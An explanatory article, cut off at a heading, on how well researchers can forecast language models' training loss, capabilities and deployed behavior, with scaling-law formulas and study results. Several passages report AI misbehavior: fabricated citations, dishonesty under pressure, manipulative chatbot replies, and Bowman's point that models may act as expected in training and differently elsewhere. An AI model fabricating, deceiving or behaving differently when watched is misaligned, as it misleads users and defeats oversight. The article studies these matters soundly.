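# How Well Researchers Can Predict AI Models: Training Loss, Capabilities and Behavior After Release

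## The three things researchers try to predict

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers would like to know how a model will turn out before spending the money. They try to forecast how well it will predict text, which tasks it will be able to do, and how it will behave once people are using it. Their forecasts have generally been good for text prediction, patchy for abilities and poor for behavior.

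### How developers make a language model

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the model text collected from across the internet, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability in a similar passage. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this to autocomplete. Pretraining runs for weeks or months over a trillion words or more and produces a base model.

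Given an instruction, a base model tends to continue it as though it were the start of a document. Developers fix this in post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on good examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalize others, based on human raters' preferences or an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. This is a problem for forecasters because the best forecasting formulas describe pretraining.

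Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and connections to other software. Developers keep changing the system after release, often by fine-tuning the models further.

### Training loss

Training loss is the average penalty a model pays for the probability it gave to each actual next token. Lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

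loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token it had to predict, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, each time with all the earlier text in view. The logarithms here are natural ones. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and the model sees "The" and has to predict the rest. With invented probabilities:

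| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| mat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The penalties add up to 6.50, and averaging them over the five tokens gives a loss of 1.30. If a larger model gave "mat" a probability of 0.40 and matched the smaller one everywhere else, its loss would be 1.16. The penalty is 0 for a token to which the model gave probability 1 and 6.9 for one to which it gave 0.001, so giving a very low probability to the token that appears raises the loss sharply.

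Developers usually report the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can memorize passages it has seen. Bowman calls this the pretraining test loss. It uses the same formula as training loss, and people informally call both "training loss" or just "loss." The loss does not depend on whether the sentence about the cat was true or useful.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

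A capability is what a model can do with good setup and prompting. A disposition, which many papers call a "propensity", is what a model tends to do in given circumstances.

Almost any current model can write a false citation with plausible authors and a plausible journal if a user asks for one. A student who asks for real references cares how often the model will invent one instead. How often this happens varies by model and subject. In *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

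These rates depend on both a model's knowledge and its disposition. A model that has not retained the right reference cannot give it, and *GhostCite* attributes the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the literature. But a model without the reference could still decline to answer, and whether it does depends on its disposition. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), only two of the 26 models ever declined. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of fabrication over all its responses, and it answered only about half the time.

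The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta model that also tested some rivals, shows a cleaner separation between capability and behavior. On 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology with dangerous uses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, though gpt-oss-120b was better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The testers also ran a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that put pressure on a model to contradict what it knows, and gpt-oss-120b scored 87.3% for honesty while Maverick scored 49.8%. Nobody could have predicted the honesty scores from the biology scores. Honesty scores can also change without further training. When the testers added text to the Code World Model's standing instructions to encourage honesty, its score rose by 12 to 13 points.

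Across a wider set of models, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety on tests of whether it would use dangerous abilities. That is almost no relationship, though the result comes from one benchmark with its own definition of safety.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

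P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds turn as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit l and one that falls at an upper limit u, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1:

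P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

A model now succeeds only if its θ falls inside a band. For example, it might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless model picks the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both get it wrong even though they can do the arithmetic. The researchers pushed six families of models toward one extreme or the other on four dispositions, and found that capability and disposition together predicted performance better than either did alone. One of the four dispositions was a preference for red over blue, so the study demonstrates a method more than it examines dangerous behavior.

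Capabilities are hard to measure even after training. A model will often fail a task but succeed when somebody rewords the request, so Bowman warns that a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. A single success is also weak evidence that the model has the skill, since it may have memorized the example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguists' distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a particular occasion). For example, a child may fail a reasoning test because they misunderstood the question.

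The third thing researchers try to predict is deployed behavior, which is what a released model does in real use. It depends on the model's dispositions, its users, its tools and the operator's instructions. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launching it in 2023, but early users still got bizarre and manipulative replies. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably indicate how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

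### Predictable loss, unpredictable everything else

The contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities, inputs and outputs comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper calls this a "paradoxical combination". Loss is predictable because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, training data and computing power. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue that, because of these laws, a developer can treat a large training run as an engineering project with a known return, and companies will keep building larger models even though nobody can tell them exactly what the models will do.

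Their clearest example for capabilities is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. They reason that a specific task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance over all text changes smoothly.

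"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls inputs unpredictable because an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. To show this, the researchers gave language models descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked which ones would re-offend, a task the models weren't built for and one the researchers think no language model should do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial tool much criticized over race. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted re-offending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

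A model's output can surprise people even when the input is clear. When researchers asked a chatbot to tell them something offensive, it listed offenses by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

The paper's case is good, but its evidence for jumps in ability comes from curves that people examined afterwards, which is weaker evidence than recorded forecasts that turned out to be wrong. One of its own results also counts against it. The toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with size, so a forecaster could have predicted at least one unwelcome tendency by extending the trend.

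Bowman took up the same contrast a year later in a survey of eight claims that he thought were widely shared among the researchers building these models, largely in private laboratories. The first is that models get predictably more capable as investment grows, and the second is that many important behaviors emerge unpredictably as a byproduct. A laboratory that trains a larger model is therefore "buying a mystery box", confident that it contains something valuable but unable to say what. His best evidence is GPT-3, whose developers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. Several months after its release, people discovered that it did better on hard problems when prompted to write out its reasoning.

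Two of Bowman's other claims are more about behavior than ability. He says that there is no reliable technique for steering what a model does, and that brief interactions with a model are often misleading. He adds that more capable models can better recognize the circumstances of their training, so they may learn to act as expected in those circumstances and differently in others.

Both papers treat the loss as predictable and nearly everything else as unpredictable, and neither compares how predictable capabilities and behavior are. Ranking the loss as most predictable, then capabilities, then behavior goes beyond the papers and needs its own evidence. The citation and honesty figures above give some reason to expect this order, since a forecaster who knew a model's capabilities exactly would still have to work out its dispositions and how people would use it.

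### What "more predictable" can mean

Someone who calls the loss more predictable than behavior could mean that anyone with the right inputs can calculate the loss from a formula. They could mean that experts judge it well, with or without a formula, as an experienced doctor may judge a patient's chances. Or they could mean that the facts available at the time determine the outcome, even if nobody yet knows how to work it out from them.

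An outcome that researchers can't predict today may still be predictable in principle, since the lack of a formula may only mean that the field is young. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup", which comes close to the much stronger claim that they can't be predicted even in principle. A curve that surprised a model's developers doesn't establish that claim. The case is stronger for behavior after release, because it depends partly on what users will type next year, which researchers can't learn by studying the model.

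Predictions also differ in whether they concern a system's average performance or its result in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, and another's depends on the fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can tell fairly well whether to get in. Two more depend on both. The last two follow no simple pattern, and knowing their average doesn't help a passenger decide whether to take a particular trip. Similarly, a developer might forecast quite accurately how many replies in a million will contain an invented citation without being able to predict which ones.

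### How to score a forecast

Relative error suits a quantity such as the loss. It is the difference between the forecast and the true value, divided by the true value. If the forecast is 1.26 and the loss turns out to be 1.20, the relative error is 5%.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

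AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen conversation in which a model misbehaved than to a randomly chosen one in which it did not. A score of 0.9 means the forecaster ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, and random guessing scores 0.5. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a forecaster can rank well and still be badly wrong about how often misbehavior occurs.

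A naive baseline is a forecast that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. Suppose a model scores 40% on some test, an expert predicts 55% for its successor, and the successor gets 50%. The expert missed by 5 points, which is better than the 10-point miss of a "no change" forecast. But if scores had been rising by 10 points with each new model, extending the trend would have given exactly 50% and beaten the expert.

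Losses vary within a narrow range, so even a poor forecast can have a small relative error. The baseline of assuming no change is easiest to forget when errors look this small. If the previous model had a loss of 1.25 and the new one has a loss of 1.20, the baseline is off by about 4%. A forecast of 1.26 is off by 5%, so it is worse than assuming no change.

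## How training loss is forecast from small training runs

To forecast the loss of a large model, developers train a set of much smaller ones. They keep the design and the mix of text the same and vary only the number of parameters and training tokens. They fit a curve to the small models' final losses and use it to calculate the loss at the size they want. Then they train the large model and compare its loss with the forecast.

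*Predict before you train* (2026) tested this kind of forecast on models that learn from records of particle jets instead of text. The researchers fitted a curve to the losses from 136 combinations of model size and compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. They then trained five models with more compute than any of the 136. The curve predicted their losses with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%.

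### The formula

The curves are power laws, meaning that every doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. If doubling the training data cuts an error by 10%, doubling it again cuts the remaining error by another 10%. The curves are easy to extend because they are straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found power laws in machine translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute. Some of these trends held across increases of more than ten-million-fold.

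Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other five numbers.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, "the cat sat on the" could be followed by "mat" or "rug". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D, and it shrinks as that amount grows. α and β set how fast the two terms shrink.

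Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two decimal places are too few for the exponents α and β, which apply to numbers in the billions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) found more precise values in comments that the DeepMind researchers had left in their source files: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their results, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3392 gives about 4,770, and 406.4 divided by 4,770 is 0.085. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.2849 gives about 2,890, and 410.7 divided by 2,890 is 0.142. Adding these two terms to E gives a predicted loss of 1.92. The rounded exponents give 1.94.

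The same arithmetic works for other models. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was four times the size of Chinchilla and took about the same compute to train.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small test model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
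| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

(The Gopher row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) Gopher's size term is tiny, so making the model even larger would have barely lowered its loss, and training it on more text would have helped more. Still, each doubling of the number of tokens cuts the data term by only 18%, and no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.69.

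Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that with Gopher's compute, a model a quarter of the size trained on about four times the data would do better. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The comparison wasn't perfectly fair because they had also improved the training method, and the newer method did better by itself in a separate experiment with a 680-million-parameter model. They got better evidence from a smaller comparison with equal compute and one training setup, in which a 2.8-billion-parameter model that followed their advice finished with a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan's.

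### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula with compute C as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c does the job of E, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises.

The simpler formula follows from the longer one if a developer always splits compute between model size and data in the way that minimizes loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. At the best split, the size and data terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, so they combine into one term proportional to 1/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the exponents above, γ is about 0.155, so 10,000 times more compute divides the loss above the floor by about four.

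OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy."

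OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before it knew the result. But its report doesn't state the size of the error and withholds GPT-4's size and compute, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Companies also have less reason to publish forecasts that miss badly.

OpenAI also helped make the forecast possible by building training methods that behave the same way at every scale. It needed them because repeatedly retraining a model of this size to adjust its settings would be too expensive. The smooth curve partly resulted from these methods, so a laboratory with a less careful setup probably wouldn't get one.

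### How large the errors usually are

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) give a better idea of typical accuracy in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families (sets of models that differ only in size and amount of training) and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the smaller models and used it to predict the losses of the largest ones.

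The best forecasts typically had a relative error of about 4%. It would be hard to do much better, since training the same model twice from different random starting values can change its loss by up to 3.5%. A baseline that assumed the large model would be no better than the best small one was off by 18% on average, so the fitted curves make forecasts much more accurate.

A 4% error is still too large for some decisions. The formula predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 2.4%, even though Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla. A developer couldn't reliably use a curve with a 4% error to choose which of the two to build. The comparison may still be right if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, but the error measure that Choshen and colleagues used doesn't record direction.

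Their practical findings are mostly about noise:

- Five small models are usually enough, and adding more small models can help as much as adding bigger ones.
- One odd training run can spoil the whole fit, and the usual statistical checks don't reveal which run it was.
- Fitting to losses from partway through each run works better than using only the final losses.
- The very start of training is misleading. For two families, OPT and Pythia, errors exceeded 15% with all the data and dropped to between 4% and 10% when the researchers threw out the first 10 billion tokens.

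The floor E matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows this with Pythia, a set of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers fitted curves to the five smallest models, none above 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the larger ones on a standard reading test. A power law with no floor was off by about 22%, and its prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the error to about 6%. On a second version of the models, trained on text without duplicates, adding a floor cut the error only to 10%.

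The power law without a floor failed because it keeps falling toward zero, while the real losses level off. Among the small models, curves with and without a floor look nearly the same, so the problem is hard to detect from the fit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that even with a floor, uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the test runs. Forecasters can partly guard against this by holding out the largest test runs, predicting them from the smaller ones, and checking whether the errors drift in one direction.

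### The disagreement over size and data

Kaplan and Hoffmann both found smooth loss curves but gave different advice. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by a little over three times each.

The error was expensive because developers followed the earlier advice for about two years. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters, while Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter.

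Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it toward the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through as stand-ins for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than a properly planned short run would have reached. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they were, so the best plan at low compute budgets seemed to need more text than it did. As budgets increased, the amount of text needed therefore appeared to grow too slowly.

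Model size also contributed to the discrepancy between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws. Many of Kaplan's models had under 100 million parameters, too few to show the slight bend in the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues saw. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work by Pearce and Song that also attributes the discrepancy to small-scale experiments. It concludes that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, though researchers have to be careful about extending them.

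Hoffmann's own fit had a mistake in it too. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colors of the dots in one of the published charts. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
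| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

One of the lead DeepMind researchers later confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The early stop also explains why the published margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

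The old and new constants predict similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.92 and 1.97, but differ much more on the best balance of model size and training data. At the best balance, α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the old constants, these products are 0.029 and 0.041 for Chinchilla, which means it should have been smaller and trained on more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, both are 0.028, so 20 tokens per parameter was about right. DeepMind's two other methods of estimating the balance had also given roughly 20, the ratio it used.

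A scaling law can predict the loss to within a few percent and still be off by a factor of three or more on how to spend the training budget, because different combinations of constants produce almost the same curve over the range that researchers have tested. Choshen and colleagues found the same thing across their model families, where the five constants varied together so closely that three numbers captured over 99% of the variation. The constants may also lack the physical meaning they appear to have. For example, two fits to largely the same data put E, which could be read as the true unpredictability of human language, at 1.69 and 1.82.

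Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reached a similar view in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field. Studies differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and how they fit the equation, and any of these differences can change the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters.

Hoffmann's formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds separate terms for model size and data, as if extra text helped a tiny model as much as a huge one. Kaplan's formula let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the approaches and reports errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller, with the greatest improvement for models trained on very little or a great deal of text for their size. Models trained on a great deal of text for their size are common in practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer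 who expects millions of users may prefer to train a small model for far longer, because it is cheaper to run.

### Changing the data or the recipe

A scaling law describes one family of models trained on one mix of text. Choshen and colleagues found that the constants often differ dramatically between families. They tried using the size constants from one family to make predictions for another, and sometimes this worked very well. For a 7-billion-parameter model in the OLMo family, they needed only data from 1-billion-parameter models to get within 1%. For Meta's OPT family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters and by 15% when they started from 30 billion.

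Small changes in the training code can change a model's loss substantially. Pythia's developers released a second version of their 6.9-billion-parameter model after fixing inconsistencies in their code. Choshen and colleagues report that the two versions' losses differ by 40%, so a curve fitted to the first would not have predicted the loss of the second.

Changing the text is a more manageable problem. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of them all computer code and others with no code at all. They paired up models that had the same number of parameters and had seen the same number of tokens, but from different datasets. The two losses in each pair fitted this equation:

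L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

The equation L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁ gives the loss on the second dataset, L₁, from the loss on the first, L₀. E₀ and E₁ are the floors for each dataset, and K and κ are the only new constants. κ was fairly near 1, between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The equation also held for six larger models that used 20 times more compute than any model in the fit.

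A laboratory that already has a scaling law for one dataset can convert it to another by training only a few models on the new dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that eight new models worked almost as well as 88.

The researchers don't expect the equation to hold if the model's design or the training method changes. They also tested how models trained on one dataset do on another, and found that once a model is good at English, getting even better at it helps very little with code. The loss on multiple-choice tests was predictable too, though less cleanly.

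### Whether reinforcement learning follows similar curves

All these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining, and current models go through a great deal of training after that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

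Reinforcement learning doesn't have a loss that plays the same role, so Khatri and colleagues forecast the pass rate, which is the share of answers the model gets right. They used math problems that came from the same collection as the training problems but which they had held back from training. A pass rate can't go above 100%, and in practice it levels off well before then, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

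R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the compute so far, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. In an invented example, the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then passes 40% of the time after 5,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 50,000 and 58% after 100,000.

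Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. For a larger Meta model, they fitted a curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the run to 45,000, and the run again followed the curve closely.

This is progress, but it is a much easier test than the GPT-4 forecast. The longest extrapolation covers less than three times the compute in the fit, compared with ten thousand times for GPT-4. Khatri and colleagues also extended a run that was already under way, while OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models. Forecasting is also easier when a curve is already close to its ceiling. In the invented example, a forecast of no change would miss by only two points. The researchers list as future work finding laws that connect reinforcement learning to model size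 and pretraining compute.

The forecasts also work only for stable training recipes. Some of the recipes the researchers tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and others did better than their rivals early on but ended up worse. Small technical choices can also change the fitted ceiling, which rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers did one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision. As in pretraining, a developer who changes the recipe after fitting a curve has to fit a new one.

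*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a harder test because it includes benchmarks from outside the training data. The researchers trained one model on math and another on math and code. They fitted two kinds of curve through step 200, one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and one that levels off, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The math model stayed closer to the rising curve. The math-and-code model leveled off, so the rising curve predicted scores that were too high, and the error grew as training went on. Using the same curve for both models at step 200 would have given a worse forecast for one of them.

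Results on single benchmarks were also less stable than the average across them. Researchers have had similar trouble with reinforcement learning outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which deals with programs that learn to act in an environment, finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws as compute grows. But it cites a 2023 study in which the score itself was hard to predict because it didn't rise smoothly.

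## Why an average is easier to forecast than its parts

In the reinforcement learning experiments, results on single benchmarks were less stable than the average across them. The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in pretraining, where the loss follows a smooth curve but the model's performance on particular tokens and tasks often doesn't.

The loss is easier to forecast than its parts partly because it is an average, which is the usual explanation. Averaging over many tokens makes the loss easy to measure, and averaging over many skills makes it change smoothly as models grow. The loss is also easier to forecast because training directly pushes it down.

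### Many tokens

Suppose a model's penalties on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3, meaning they typically lie about 3 from their mean. An estimate of the loss from n tokens then has a typical sampling error of 3/√n.

| Test tokens | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001 |

Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so the error in the average loss is somewhat larger than it would be if tokens were independent. A developer with a billion test tokens can still measure the loss very precisely.

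The size of the test doesn't explain why the loss changes smoothly with scale, because a big test measures a sudden jump just as precisely. If GPT-3's testers had used a million addition problems, the sampling error on each score would have been under 0.05 percentage points, but the scores would still have jumped between the two largest versions.

Testing on more tokens doesn't remove the random variation between training runs either, though average scores hide much of it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten copies of each of five small Pythia models. The copies differed only in their random starting values and in how the training text was shuffled into batches. Copies of the same size generally got similar scores on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which on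 four-option questions means choosing the same answer about 62% of the time. A forecaster could predict an eleventh copy's score quite well, but its answer to a given question much less well.

### Many skills

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally valuable skills to learn and learns each one suddenly. Each skill then accounts for 0.1% of the total improvement in loss, too little to see on a chart. If the model learns the skills at random points over ten doublings of compute, it will learn about 100 in each doubling, give or take 10. Someone who extends the trend will miss by about 1% of the total improvement. But they can only say that the model has a 10% chance of learning a particular skill in a given doubling.

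The example depends on the model learning the skills at different times. If 300 of them shared a prerequisite and the model learned them right after it, 30% of the improvement would come at once.

Equal skills also don't give a power law. Here every doubling removes the same amount of loss, whereas in a power law every doubling removes the same fraction of what is left. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, get a power law by making three assumptions:

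1. Models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and each one is either learned or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn them in that order. A larger model therefore knows what a smaller one knows, plus more.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law. The kth most common one comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

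A model that has learned the first n quanta still has extra loss whenever a prediction requires one of the others. Its loss above the floor is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta from n+1 onward, which is roughly 1/n^α.

For example, if α is 1, the most common quantum comes up 61% of the time and the next one 15% of the time. After the model has learned 10 quanta, the rest together come up 5.8% of the time, falling to 3.0% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. If a model with twice the parameters can hold twice as many quanta, each doubling of size halves the remaining loss. Real models improve much more slowly. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, doubling the size cuts the size term by 21%.

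Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 500 made-up tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to say whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. As the networks got more parameters or data, they learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a power law. In a similar experiment with 64 tasks, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*) found that the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop for the median task.

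The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that each token in the second group depends on several quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

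Their check on the power law in frequencies is weak too. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them and treated each group as a quantum. Pythia's loss curve, fitted without a floor, implied that the group sizes should fall off with an exponent of 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Hoffmann's exponent, which comes from a formula with a floor, would imply 1.34, so the measurement is compatible with both.

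For *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained over 110 language models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch and then stayed low. These drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing. From only the timing of the drops and one average shape, the researchers could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell as they increased training steps, data or model size.

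The loss on the same tokens also fell at similar points in three runs with different random seeds, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause. Using this timing to give more weight to training samples whose tokens were about to be learned made the loss fall 11% faster.

However, Wang and colleagues fitted one main fall in loss per token, so their method can't show whether a token depends on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that some tokens do. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digit positions. When they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters were moving, they found a separate skill, carrying a digit, that the ordinary loss curves had hidden.

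### The number that training pushes down

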